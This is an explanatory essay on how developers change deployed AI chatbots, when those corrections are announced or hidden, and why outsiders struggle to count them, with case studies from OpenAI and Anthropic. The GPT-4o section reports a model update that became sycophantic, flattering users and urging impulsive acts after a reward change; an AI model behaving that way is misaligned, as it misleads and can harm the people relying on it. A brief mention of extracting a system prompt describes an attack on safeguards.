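# Visible and hidden corrections to AI systems: which are more common, and how outsiders could tell

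## What counts as a correction, and what makes it visible or hidden

An AI chatbot replies to users' messages. It is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The company that builds the system, its developer, usually keeps changing it after release. It may retrain the model because the answers flatter people, add an instruction that keeps replies short, or tighten a filter after someone has found a way around it. The developer announces some of these changes, mentions others only late in a technical document, and never mentions the rest. To find out whether visible changes outnumber hidden ones, we first have to establish what can change and what it would take for people to know about it.

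### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen they can take with their blood-pressure tablets. The request passes through several parts of the system, and the developer can change the answer at each one.

Many products offer several models under one name, and early in handling each request, a router picks one of them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a published report on the model's testing, risks and safeguards, ChatGPT's router for GPT-5 chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and hints such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as users switching models by hand, so the routing could change from day to day without any release. Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller model took over. The whole system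 was called GPT-5, and Fortune (2025) reported that many users assumed it was a single model. OpenAI distinguished the GPT-5 in ChatGPT from the GPT-5 it offered to programmers.

The chosen model receives the user's question along with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator that users normally never see. It might tell the model to be brief, or to advise people to check drug interactions with a pharmacist. Because a system prompt is ordinary text, a developer can change it as fast as it can ship any small software change, and the model keeps its name. In April 2026, after several weeks of testing, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, added a line to the prompt of its programming tool Claude Code that capped most final replies at 100 words. It removed the line four days later, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

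A classifier is a separate model that screens the request, the answer or both. It typically produces a score, and above some threshold the system refuses, adds a warning or hands the request to another model. Moving the threshold only requires changing one number, while retraining the classifier takes longer. Neither changes the main model or its name, yet a classifier that screens for self-harm could start blocking a question about maximum doses that it allowed the day before.

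If the system searches the web or a store of documents, the answer also depends on what the search returns. A developer can add or remove sources, or withdraw a tool, within a day, and can choose whether to change the system's name. In November 2026, OpenAI paired some of its models with clinical software and a dedicated index of medical sources and gave the combinations separate names, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). It could later edit that index without changing those names.

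The model then generates the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Weights are usually the slowest thing to change, because the developer has to collect data, train and test. A new base model takes months, but updates to an existing one can be much faster (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023, *Deployment corrections*). Companies differ in whether they rename a model when its weights change. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind an identifier stay fixed, and new weights get a new identifier. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 and kept the name (OpenAI, 2026).

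Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much they write. A company can change the default setting without retraining the model. Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code from high to medium in March 2026 and raised it five weeks later, without changing the model names.

Finally, a company can change a model's numerical precision or its serving software. Rounding each weight from a 16-bit number to eight or four bits, which engineers call quantization, reduces memory use and running costs but changes some of the model's answers. The conversion often needs no retraining, and the company doesn't have to rename the model. Engineers also constantly revise the serving software, which groups requests, stores repeated work and picks each token from the model's probabilities. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that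 GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster on a reworked serving system with its weights unchanged. Such a change need not alter any answers, but Anthropic acknowledges that infrastructure updates occasionally produce small differences in behaviour under an unchanged identifier.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort such changes into three layers. The model layer includes the weights and their quantized versions. The system layer includes prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing and the reasoning budget. The surface layer includes differences between a chatbot and the programming interface to the same model, and switches from one model to another mid-conversation. They argue that current governance frameworks focus mainly on the model layer, while many changes happen in the system layer. The ibuprofen question supports this argument, because its answer can change in eight places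 and only the weights are regularly tied to the model's public name, though not at every company.

### Snapshots, aliases, endpoints and hosts

Programmers use a model through an API, an interface that their software can call. An endpoint is one model served by one provider through an API, and each call to it includes a model name.

A snapshot name should denote one fixed version, and it often contains a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. An alias is a stable name whose underlying version can change. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. According to a 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company typically moved its aliases within a week of a new snapshot's release. Google Cloud's auto-updated aliases switch to the latest stable version of its Gemini models when one becomes available. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows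 whatever model ChatGPT is using, and OpenAI listed six dated releases or updates for it between May and November 2026. Customers who want stable behaviour can often pin a snapshot instead. When OpenAI moved several audio aliases to newer versions in January 2026, it told customers which older snapshots they could go back to.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Since the 4.6 generation of Claude, Anthropic has left the date out of snapshot names, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a snapshot. A snapshot's weights are fixed, but Anthropic says other parts of the system can change, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. It tells customers who notice odd behaviour under a stable identifier that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

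A host is a company that serves models, often ones made by others, as Amazon and Microsoft do through their cloud businesses. A host controls some of the layers itself. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default and OpenAI's own API does not, so the same version of GPT-5 can behave differently in the two places. They also found one host serving OpenAI's openly released model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while another did not disclose its precision. A difference between two hosts is therefore not evidence of a change at either. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) distinguishes such differences between copies from changes over time. Comparing last month's answer from one host with today's answer from another mixes the two up.

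Most outsiders have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights, the system prompt or the logs. Some providers also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. These reveal far more than the text alone, but OpenAI does not offer them for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. As far as someone with black-box access can tell, a new answer to the ibuprofen question could come from any of the eight places or from chance, since serving software commonly draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

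### What a correction is

A correction is a change that a developer makes to a deployed AI system in order to alter its outputs. A change that makes the outputs worse still counts.

The definition excludes accidental faults, though they can look like corrections to a user. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped an efficiency change to Claude Code with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning and made it forgetful. Only the repair two weeks later counts as a correction. The definition also excludes changes made to save money or time, when the developer accepts the effect on answers as a side effect. For example, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to cut long delays, knowing from its own tests that the results would be slightly less intelligent. Restoring the default was a correction, because Anthropic did it to give users the better answers they preferred. The 100-word cap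 was also a correction because it was meant to shorten replies, although it also hurt the quality of the code.

Launching a new model is not a correction if customers can choose whether to move to it. Moving an existing alias to the new model is a correction if the developer wants the outputs to change, because it changes a system that people already use. When a model gets a dose wrong, or apologises and revises its answer after the user objects, that is not a correction, because the developer has not changed anything.

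Whether a change counts as a correction depends on intent, which outsiders cannot observe. Lower reasoning effort and a cap on length might both give users thinner answers, and outsiders can tell the two apart only from Anthropic's own account. An outside test can show that a system changed, but not by itself that the change was a correction. A count of detected changes will therefore include faults and cost-saving measures unless the developer explains each change.

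The word "correction" also has an older, narrower use. O'Brien, Ee and Williams used "deployment corrections" to mean emergency restrictions on access to a model already on the market, intended to guard against catastrophic risk. They listed limits on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its capabilities or features, bans on certain uses, and full shutdown. Some of these measures, such as an output filter, change what the system outputs in reply to a given request, but others, such as banning an abusive customer, don't.

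### Hidden corrections and silent updates

A correction is visible when the people it affects learn of it as it is made, through a public announcement or a notice in the product. It is hidden when they do not learn of it then, even if the developer has documented it elsewhere or discloses it later.

Abraham and Bucknall study a related category, the silent update. Their main definition is a change to a deployed system that "materially affects user-facing behavior without corresponding public disclosure". This definition does not depend on the developer's purpose, so an unannounced switch to lower precision or a bug qualifies if the effect on users is large enough. In this respect silent updates are a wider category than hidden corrections, so evidence that silent updates are common does not establish that hidden corrections are.

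A correction can also be hidden without being silent. Public disclosure is enough to stop a change from being silent, but it does not make the correction visible to a user who has no reason to read the document. Abraham and Bucknall also give a stricter definition for scoring companies, in which a change is silent unless there is disclosure "linking the change to a specific named version and effective date". A blog post about friendlier answers that gives no version or date would not meet this standard. A full account published a month late might meet it, even though the correction would have been hidden for that month. The stricter definition also drops the requirement that the effect be material, so the two definitions could give different totals for the same set of changes.

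### Who, when, where and how much

Calling a correction visible or hidden compresses several separate facts.

The first is who learns of the correction. When a hospital builds a symptom checker on a developer's model, the hospital is the developer's customer and its patients are the users. If the developer emails only the hospital about a correction, the correction is visible to the hospital but hidden from the patients. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency in which a company cuts the number of prompts its customers can send per hour. The company emails its customers, posts a notice in the API portal and informs government agencies and industry partners, but these notices don't go to the people who use the customers' products. Regulators may also learn of a change weeks before the public does, or weeks after.

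Developers can give notice of a change before it happens, when it takes effect, afterwards or never. They commonly give advance notice when they retire a model. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI gave six months' warning for a group of transcription models. Notice given afterwards can be thorough and still arrive too late for someone who relied on the old behaviour in the meantime.

A correction's visibility also depends on where the developer puts the information, which could be in the product, in a changelog (a dated list of changes, mostly for programmers) or deep in a long report. The most direct notice is a message sent to the user or the customer's software when an intervention affects that particular request. Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways in which information about an update can fail people: nobody recorded it in a usable form, the user cannot reach it in time, or the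 user can reach it but cannot understand it. In the second case, for example, a clinician treating an emergency may be entitled to read the update notes but unable to do so in time.

Notices also vary in detail: they may disclose only that something changed, or also what changed, why, and with what effect. OpenAI's changelog entries for chat-latest give the date of an update and a link for further reading. Its September 2026 entry on a fault in image handling names the affected models, describes the damage and advises customers to rerun their tests. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that announcing every update would overwhelm users with trivial details, and that developers should tell each group about the changes that matter to how it relies on the system. That is sensible, but someone has to decide which changes matter, and at present that is usually the developer.

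Four invented cases show how the answers combine.

| Invented case | Who learns of it | When | Where | How much | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer adds a line to the system prompt that makes answers about drug doses more cautious | All users | As it takes effect | Banner in the app | What changed and why | Visible correction |
| A developer adjusts a classifier so that some biology questions go to a weaker model | Readers of the system card | The same day | Page 140 of the card | What and why | Hidden correction, publicly documented |
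| A developer retrains the model behind an alias to make it flatter people less | The public | Three weeks later, after complaints | Blog post | What, why and with what effect | Hidden correction, disclosed later |
| A host rounds a model's weights to four bits to save money, and its arithmetic gets worse | Nobody outside the host | Never | Nowhere | Nothing | Silent update, not a correction |

The biology case is the most likely to cause arguments. The developer can fairly reply that it published everything, but a student whose question goes to the weaker model sees the usual name and a poorer answer, and has no reason to suspect that page 140 of a published document explains why. A one-line note under the answer that another model had replied would have made the correction visible to her. The change is not a silent update under Abraham and Bucknall's main definition, but it may be one under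 their stricter definition, depending on whether page 140 gives a version and a date.

A correction listed in a changelog is harder to classify. The entry announces it to programmers who subscribe to the changelog, so it is visible to them, but it is hidden from a patient using a hospital symptom checker that runs on the same model.

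## Why counting the known cases does not answer the question

Suppose someone listed every correction known outside the AI companies and found that two-thirds were visible. That would not show that visible corrections are more common, because hidden ones are harder to find out about. Visible corrections are announced, but outsiders learn of a hidden one only if somebody notices it or the developer discloses it later.

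### Two counts and two unknown shares

Let v be the number of announced corrections on the list and h the number of hidden ones. If a is the share of all announced corrections that reached the list, and d is the share of all hidden corrections that anyone ever discovered, then the estimated totals are v/a announced corrections and h/d hidden ones. Hidden corrections outnumber announced ones when h/d is greater than v/a, or equivalently, when d/a is less than h/v.

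To estimate the size of a partly observed population, statisticians essentially estimate the probability that an item is seen at all, then scale up the observed count accordingly (*Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*, 2021).

Invented numbers show how much the answer depends on the two shares. The list has 20 announced corrections and 10 hidden ones, so h/v is 0.5. If the compiler found every announcement, a is 1 and there were 20 visible corrections in all. The answer then flips at d = 0.5. The last column shows the result if the compiler found only one announcement in five.

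| Share of hidden corrections discovered (d) | Estimated hidden total | Compared with 20 visible (a = 1) | Compared with 100 visible (a = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Fewer hidden | Fewer hidden |
| 0.5 | 20 | Equal | Fewer hidden |
| 0.1 | 100 | More hidden | Equal |
| 0.05 | 200 | More hidden | More hidden |

The list is identical in every row, so no amount of care in compiling it will tell us which row we are in.

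Even if we knew d exactly, the estimated total could be far off. If there were 100 hidden corrections and each had a one-in-ten chance of discovery, between 4 and 16 would usually be discovered, giving an estimated total between 40 and 160.

Hidden corrections also take time to discover. *Fixseeker* (2025), a paper on detecting unannounced security fixes, gives the example of a critical flaw in the Linux operating system that developers fixed in March 2017 and disclosed in September. A count of hidden fixes taken that June would have missed it. Recent hidden corrections to AI systems have likewise had less time to come to light than older ones, so a list of known cases can make developers look more open in recent years than they were.

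### Why either share could be low

When a hidden correction works as intended, users get a slightly different answer and have no reason to complain. The hidden corrections that people discover are therefore likely to be those that were conspicuous or went wrong. If outsiders discovered 90% of 10 conspicuous hidden corrections and 1% of 90 subtle ones, they would find about ten in total, nine of them conspicuous. Someone reading that list might conclude that hidden corrections are rare and usually cause trouble, when most were subtle and passed without incident.

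The record of visible corrections is also incomplete. Journalists rarely write about routine release notes, such as OpenAI's changelog entries for chat-latest. Someone who counts corrections from press coverage could easily miss most of the announced ones and so underestimate how open developers are.

Announced corrections missing from the count are much easier to find than hidden ones. For companies that keep changelogs, a patient researcher can read every entry and raise *a* to nearly 1, although some entries will be too vague to classify. Nobody outside a company can raise *d* that far.

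Hearing nothing about secret changes is weak evidence that developers make few of them, unless our sources would have found out and told us. The common reply that we would have heard if there were many depends on that condition. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined this kind of reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). *The epistemology of absence-based inference* presents his account, which centers on epistemic coverage, roughly the condition that your sources would have learned of something and told you.

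Coverage here means a high d. If a developer had made ten hidden corrections and outsiders had an independent 50% chance of discovering each, the chance that they would discover none would be about one in a thousand. With a hundred corrections and a 1% chance of discovering each, it would be 37%. We would certainly have heard if a popular chatbot had stopped answering medical questions altogether, but we might well not have heard if it had begun to recommend a pharmacist slightly more often.

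A developer's silence is a separate kind of evidence. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* suggests that silence is often informative when a source would like to say something but is constrained, for example by the need to be accurate. If users accuse a developer of secretly changing a model, and the developer would benefit from denying it but doesn't, its silence supports the accusation. The silence is much weaker evidence if the developer never comments on such complaints, and no evidence if nobody has asked.

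### What to count as one correction

Both totals also depend on the unit counted. In another invented example, a developer announces one chatbot update that changes five behaviours and affects two million requests in a month. In the same month, it adjusts four filters without telling anyone. Each filter changes one behaviour and affects 50,000 requests, and one of them now blocks questions about drug doses.

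| Unit (all numbers invented) | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 1 | 4 |
| Changed behaviours | 5 | 4 |
| Affected requests | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Requests that leave someone seriously worse off | 1,000 | 6,000 |

Hidden corrections are more common when counted by update or weighted by harm, while visible ones are more common when counted by behaviour or by request. The best unit depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether a company keeps proper release notes would count updates, while someone worried about patients would weight by harm.

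Counting updates can miss hidden corrections, because an announced update can contain them. This also happens in ordinary software. In *Open or Sneaky?*, Imtiaz, Khanom and Williams (2021) examined the release notes for security fixes in open-source packages, which are publicly readable code that other programs build on. In 48 of 499 cases, the notes mentioned other changes but left out the security fix. Someone counting updates would record these releases as announced, even though the security fixes in them were hidden.

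Counting updates can also make one decision look like dozens of cases. *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) reported 131 journal articles that were changed after publication without a correction note or any other sign. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Stealth corrections’* (2024), 76 of them came from a single journal. If those 76 resulted from one editorial practice, the 131 articles would reflect at most 56 practices. Similarly, if an AI developer applies the same new filter to 12 models, a count of updates would record 12 cases for one decision.

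The four quantities in the formula must all use the same unit, and changing the unit changes d as well. Outsiders are more likely to notice a correction that affects millions of requests than one that affects a few hundred. So they might discover only a tenth of hidden corrections, but that tenth could account for most of the affected requests.

The most harmful cases do not necessarily come to light. Davies and Ormosi studied cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices up, and estimated on cautious assumptions that the harm from undetected cartels is at least twice the harm from detected ones. Hidden corrections to AI systems may be nothing like this, but a count that weights cases by harm still needs its own estimate of the harm it misses.

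### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals live in an area they cannot search completely. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then make a second catch and check what share of it is marked. The method also works with two lists made by independent searches.

Suppose one group of researchers finds 20 hidden corrections and another, working separately, finds 15. Six appear on both lists, so the first group found 40% of the second group's 15. If it also found 40% of all hidden corrections, the total is 20 divided by 0.4, which is 50. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap. Between them the groups found 29 different corrections, so an estimated 21 remain undiscovered and d is 29/50, or 0.58.

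*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) explains that two searches of a small population keep finding the same items, so their overlap helps indicate the population's size. The overlap is a reliable guide only if finding a correction in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Searches for changes to AI systems would probably fail this condition, since most people notice the same sorts of changes, such as a new tone, a sudden refusal or a much shorter answer.

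Suppose there are 100 hidden corrections, 40 conspicuous and 60 subtle. Each group finds half of the conspicuous ones but only one in twenty of the subtle ones, so each finds 23. About ten of these, nearly all conspicuous, appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of a little over 50, about half the true number. The lists overlap this much because both groups miss most of the subtle corrections, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many remain unfound.

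Some corrections cannot appear on either list because no available method can detect them. If there were 500 of these as well, both counts, the overlap and the estimate would stay the same. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) therefore recommends estimating only the number of items that have a non-negligible chance of being seen. For AI systems, that would mean estimating the number of detectable hidden corrections and making no claim about the rest.

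The estimate can also be too high. If one group watches only chatbots and the other only programming interfaces, they will have few findings in common, however thorough they are. They will also appear to have fewer in common than they do if both notice the same correction but describe it so differently that nobody matches the two reports. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* warns that ignoring differences in how easy items are to find may bias the result in arbitrary ways.

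More data doesn't remove the difficulty. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) points out that every such estimate rests on an assumption about the unseen items, which the data cannot test. Two models can fit the same lists equally well and give very different totals. The paper advises against publishing an estimate if no suitable assumption can be found. That advice seems right for AI corrections at present, at least for a total meant to include the undetectable ones.

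Researchers have nevertheless estimated detection rates for other things that companies hide. In *A tip of the iceberg?*, Ormosi applied capture-recapture to cartels. The results suggested that authorities discover less than a fifth of the companies involved.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen's former clients came under extra scrutiny, which exposed existing frauds. If those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the difference in detected fraud between the two groups shows how much normally escapes notice. The researchers concluded that only about one-third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and they treat their figure for undetected fraud as a lower bound.

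Neither rate can go straight into the formula, because auditors and competition authorities look for fraud and cartels as part of their job and can demand internal documents of a kind that nobody outside an AI company can see. Researchers could still copy the Arthur Andersen method if a lawsuit about something else exposed a developer's complete internal record of changes. They could then check how many of its hidden corrections outsiders had already found, though that developer might not be typical.

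### Fields with a fuller record

Outsiders do not need to estimate when they can see every version of something, because they can count the changes and check how many came with a notice.

Journal articles don't offer such a record. Aquarius and colleagues collected their 131 cases from their own observations, a website where readers discuss published papers, and the social media accounts of people who investigate research misconduct. In *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity*, Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2026) added 32 more, bringing the total to 163, and said one must assume these are only a small minority. They have a value for h but not for d, and the same is true for AI systems.

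Their work does show that a company's assurances can settle little. The publisher Elsevier had said that it does not correct articles without a formal notice, but the update reports three new cases in which an image in one of its articles changed without one. Another publisher, MDPI, denied that removing an article from the web page of a special issue, a themed collection within a journal, counts as a stealth correction.

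Changes to clinical trials are much better documented. Researchers register a trial in a public database and state its primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. They can edit the entry later, but some registries keep every earlier version. In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) used these histories to study a random sample of 292 randomised trials completed at German university medical centres between 2009 and 2017. They compared the registry versions with one another and with the published results.

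In 161 of the 292 trials (55%), the primary outcome had changed after the trial started. Only two of those 161 publications said so. In 41 trials, the latest registry entry matched the publication, so the change was visible only in older versions of the entry. The share falls to 23% if only major changes count, such as adding or dropping an outcome, and a count of AI corrections would also depend on the definition. Reviewers agreed only moderately on whether a publication differed from its registry entry, and Holst and colleagues did not check whether the researchers had reported a change in another paper. Still, the gap between 159 unreported changes and two reported ones is too large for these problems to reverse. A smaller study, *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, found switched primary outcomes in 23 of 101 trials,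 and none of the articles mentioned the switch.

Open-source software gives a less one-sided picture. Imtiaz and colleagues took 350 security advisories, which are public notices describing a vulnerability, and looked up the releases that contained the fixes. Some fixes went into several releases, so this gave 499 cases. The release notes mentioned the security fix in 307 of them, or 61.5%. Leaving out releases that had no notes raises the figure to 84.5%. But the sample contained only vulnerabilities that eventually got an advisory. This excluded fixes that stayed secret, so the true share of announced fixes is probably lower.

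Ramsauer, Bulwahn and colleagues (2020), in *The Sound of Silence*, started from the code instead. Linux developers are supposed to send changes to a public mailing list before anyone adds them. The researchers tried to match 30,396 code changes with seven months of messages from all 200 public lists, and could not match 1,240. Some of these were failures of the matching software, and many others were harmless, including small stylistic edits that maintainers had forgotten to send to a list. Only 29, which fixed 12 vulnerabilities, were security fixes that had never been discussed publicly beforehand. Treating every unmatched change as a secret security fix would have overstated the number more than fortyfold. Detected changes to AI systems need the same sorting, but outsiders can't read the code or expect the people who made the change to explain it.

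The reasons for secrecy also differ. According to *Fixseeker*, guidelines for handling vulnerabilities recommend that programmers not mention security when they describe a fix, to protect people who have not yet installed it. That reason mostly disappears with a hosted chatbot, because its users don't have to install anything. But a developer may still worry that describing a tightened filter will help people get around it.

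Even open-source projects differ widely in how often they mention security when describing security fixes. *Learning to Catch Security Patches* (2020) reports that 15% of known security fixes in the network tool Wireshark had descriptions with no security-related term, compared with 37% in Linux and 99% in the encryption library OpenSSL. A rate measured at one AI developer may therefore be a poor guide to another.

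## Corrections that developers announced

Developers usually announce a correction in a sentence or two, but in a few cases a company has published a long account of what it changed, what went wrong and what it undid. Three of these accounts, one from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, include enough dates to compare when each company acted with when it told people. The accounts also mention earlier changes that the company had announced poorly or not at all.

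### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had meant to improve the model's default personality. It trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting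 flattery.

This can happen as in the following example, which uses invented scores. Suppose an honest answer gets 8 from the main signal and 5 from users' ratings, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.1 to 6.9. If a second adjustment raises their share to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

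Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, although nobody in that round of testing named sycophancy as the problem. The company's evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. A small group of users had also tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares versions on real users, and seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it, and complaints followed. Late on Sunday night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

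OpenAI published its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April, five days after the rollout began, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). VentureBeat also mentions acknowledgments by OpenAI engineers, so the first admission may have come slightly earlier. In the statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It left out the new reward signal, the testers' doubts and Sunday's change to the prompt, but included all three in a longer account on 2 May. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had called the first post "relatively thin", and he welcomed the second in *2nd May 2025* (2025).

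Users therefore heard about the rollback more or less as it happened, but they had heard much less about the update itself. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and that it had included too little about them in its release notes. The update was a correction, because OpenAI intended it to change the model's answers, and it was effectively hidden from most of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

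The second post also contains two versions of a promise. OpenAI first says it will communicate proactively about its updates to the models in ChatGPT, subtle or not, and explain their known limitations. Further down, it says it will try to communicate subtle changes that can meaningfully alter how people interact with ChatGPT. The later version leaves OpenAI to decide which changes are meaningful, and it had just misjudged that.

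OpenAI still did not publish the weights of the reward signals, the evaluation scores or the wording of the system prompt. It said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, each combining many small adjustments, but it explained only the failed one in detail. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback and compared the two versions.

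Outsiders had one useful document, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave and includes a section on avoiding sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, cited it to Fortune the day before the rollback as evidence that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed from the company's. Without a published standard like this, users could not have shown that the flattery was unintended.

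### Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three accidental faults in the systems that run its Claude models. The first began on 5 August 2025, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to that model. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unexpectedly sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

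How common the fault looks depends on whether one counts requests or people. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. The fault was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

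The second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or produced obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change that caused it on 2 September.

The third bug has a longer history. To choose each token, Claude's software finds the most probable candidates and draws one of them at random. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at a setting where the model should always choose it. Parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and ranked different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the underlying cause and took the workaround out. This exposed another bug that the workaround had been masking, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely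 wrong results.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

IsDown's *Model output quality* (2025) reproduces a status notice from Anthropic dated 9 September, five weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic said in the notice that it had opened an incident the week before and had found and resolved two issues. On 12 September it added that one of the issues also affected Opus 3, an older model. In its full account, published on 17 September, Anthropic listed three faults and said the routing fix had reached all of its own platform by 16 September, so the 9 September notice had been premature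 in calling the issues resolved.

By then some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money at their expense. *9th September 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's reply that it never intentionally degrades quality "as a result of demand or other factors". Outsiders could not check this, because a misrouted request and a deliberately cheaper model can produce the same poor answer. The later account makes the denial more believable because it includes specific dates, code and the demonstration that Anthropic had shared with the shortcut's designers to show them the third bug.

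Anthropic gave no rates for the second and third faults, no total number of people affected and no measure of how much worse the answers became. It noted in a footnote that the repaired sampling code may treat borderline tokens slightly differently, so a few customers might need to readjust a setting. The company said that it doesn't usually publish this much about its infrastructure and had made an exception because the problems were so extensive and complex. It might not have published such an account of a smaller fault.

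### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's account of 23 April 2026 covers two deliberate changes, a lower default for reasoning effort and a 100-word cap on replies, and an accidental fault that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. Users had been complaining since early March, but each change affected a different group on a different schedule, so together they looked like a general, patchy decline. Anthropic says that neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

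In this case, anyone can check what Anthropic disclosed at the time, because its changelog for Claude Code lists the changes in each version with their dates. The changelog listed the lowering of the default and its reversal, but not the introduction or repair of the reasoning fault, or the addition or removal of the length limit.

In the changelog entry of 4 March, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 "now defaults to medium effort for Max and Team subscribers" and explained how to change the setting. It also announced the change in a dialog in the product. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the discussion site Hacker News as bcherny, said that the dialog let people opt out and that the program displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it. This was unusually open, but Anthropic described medium effort in the changelog as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness"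 and did not disclose until April that it had found in its own tests that answers would be slightly less intelligent.

Although Anthropic had told users about the change, they soon reported that Claude Code felt less capable. Anthropic responded by making the setting more prominent, but most people left it at medium. The company eventually concluded that it had chosen the wrong default.

Anthropic's account dates the reversal to 7 April, but the changelog entry for that day lists high effort as restored only for Team and Enterprise users and for those who pay through the programming interface or a cloud host. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) lists the return to high effort on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for individual Pro and Max subscribers among that week's changes, and NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*, a copy of the release notes, puts it in version 2.1.117.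 According to Anthropic's account, all three issues were resolved one version earlier, in 2.1.116. Unless the company had already switched these subscribers without mentioning it in the release notes, its account dates their reversal about two weeks too early.

The reasoning fault came from a change meant to save time and money. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, so that it had less text to reprocess. Because of a bug, it kept clearing reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working but lost track of why it had made its earlier decisions. The repeated clearing also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

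The bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of testing. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. They released the repair on 10 April, but users learned of it only from the account 13 days later. The changelog for that day mentions a different fault, in which resumed sessions lost context, so a user looking for an explanation could easily have blamed the wrong fault.

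Anthropic added the length limit on 16 April because Opus 4.7, released that day, tended to write at length. The instruction capped final replies and limited text between tool calls to 25 words. Tests before the release had found no problem. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. That day's release notes, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.116*, do not mention the withdrawal, which the company disclosed three days later.

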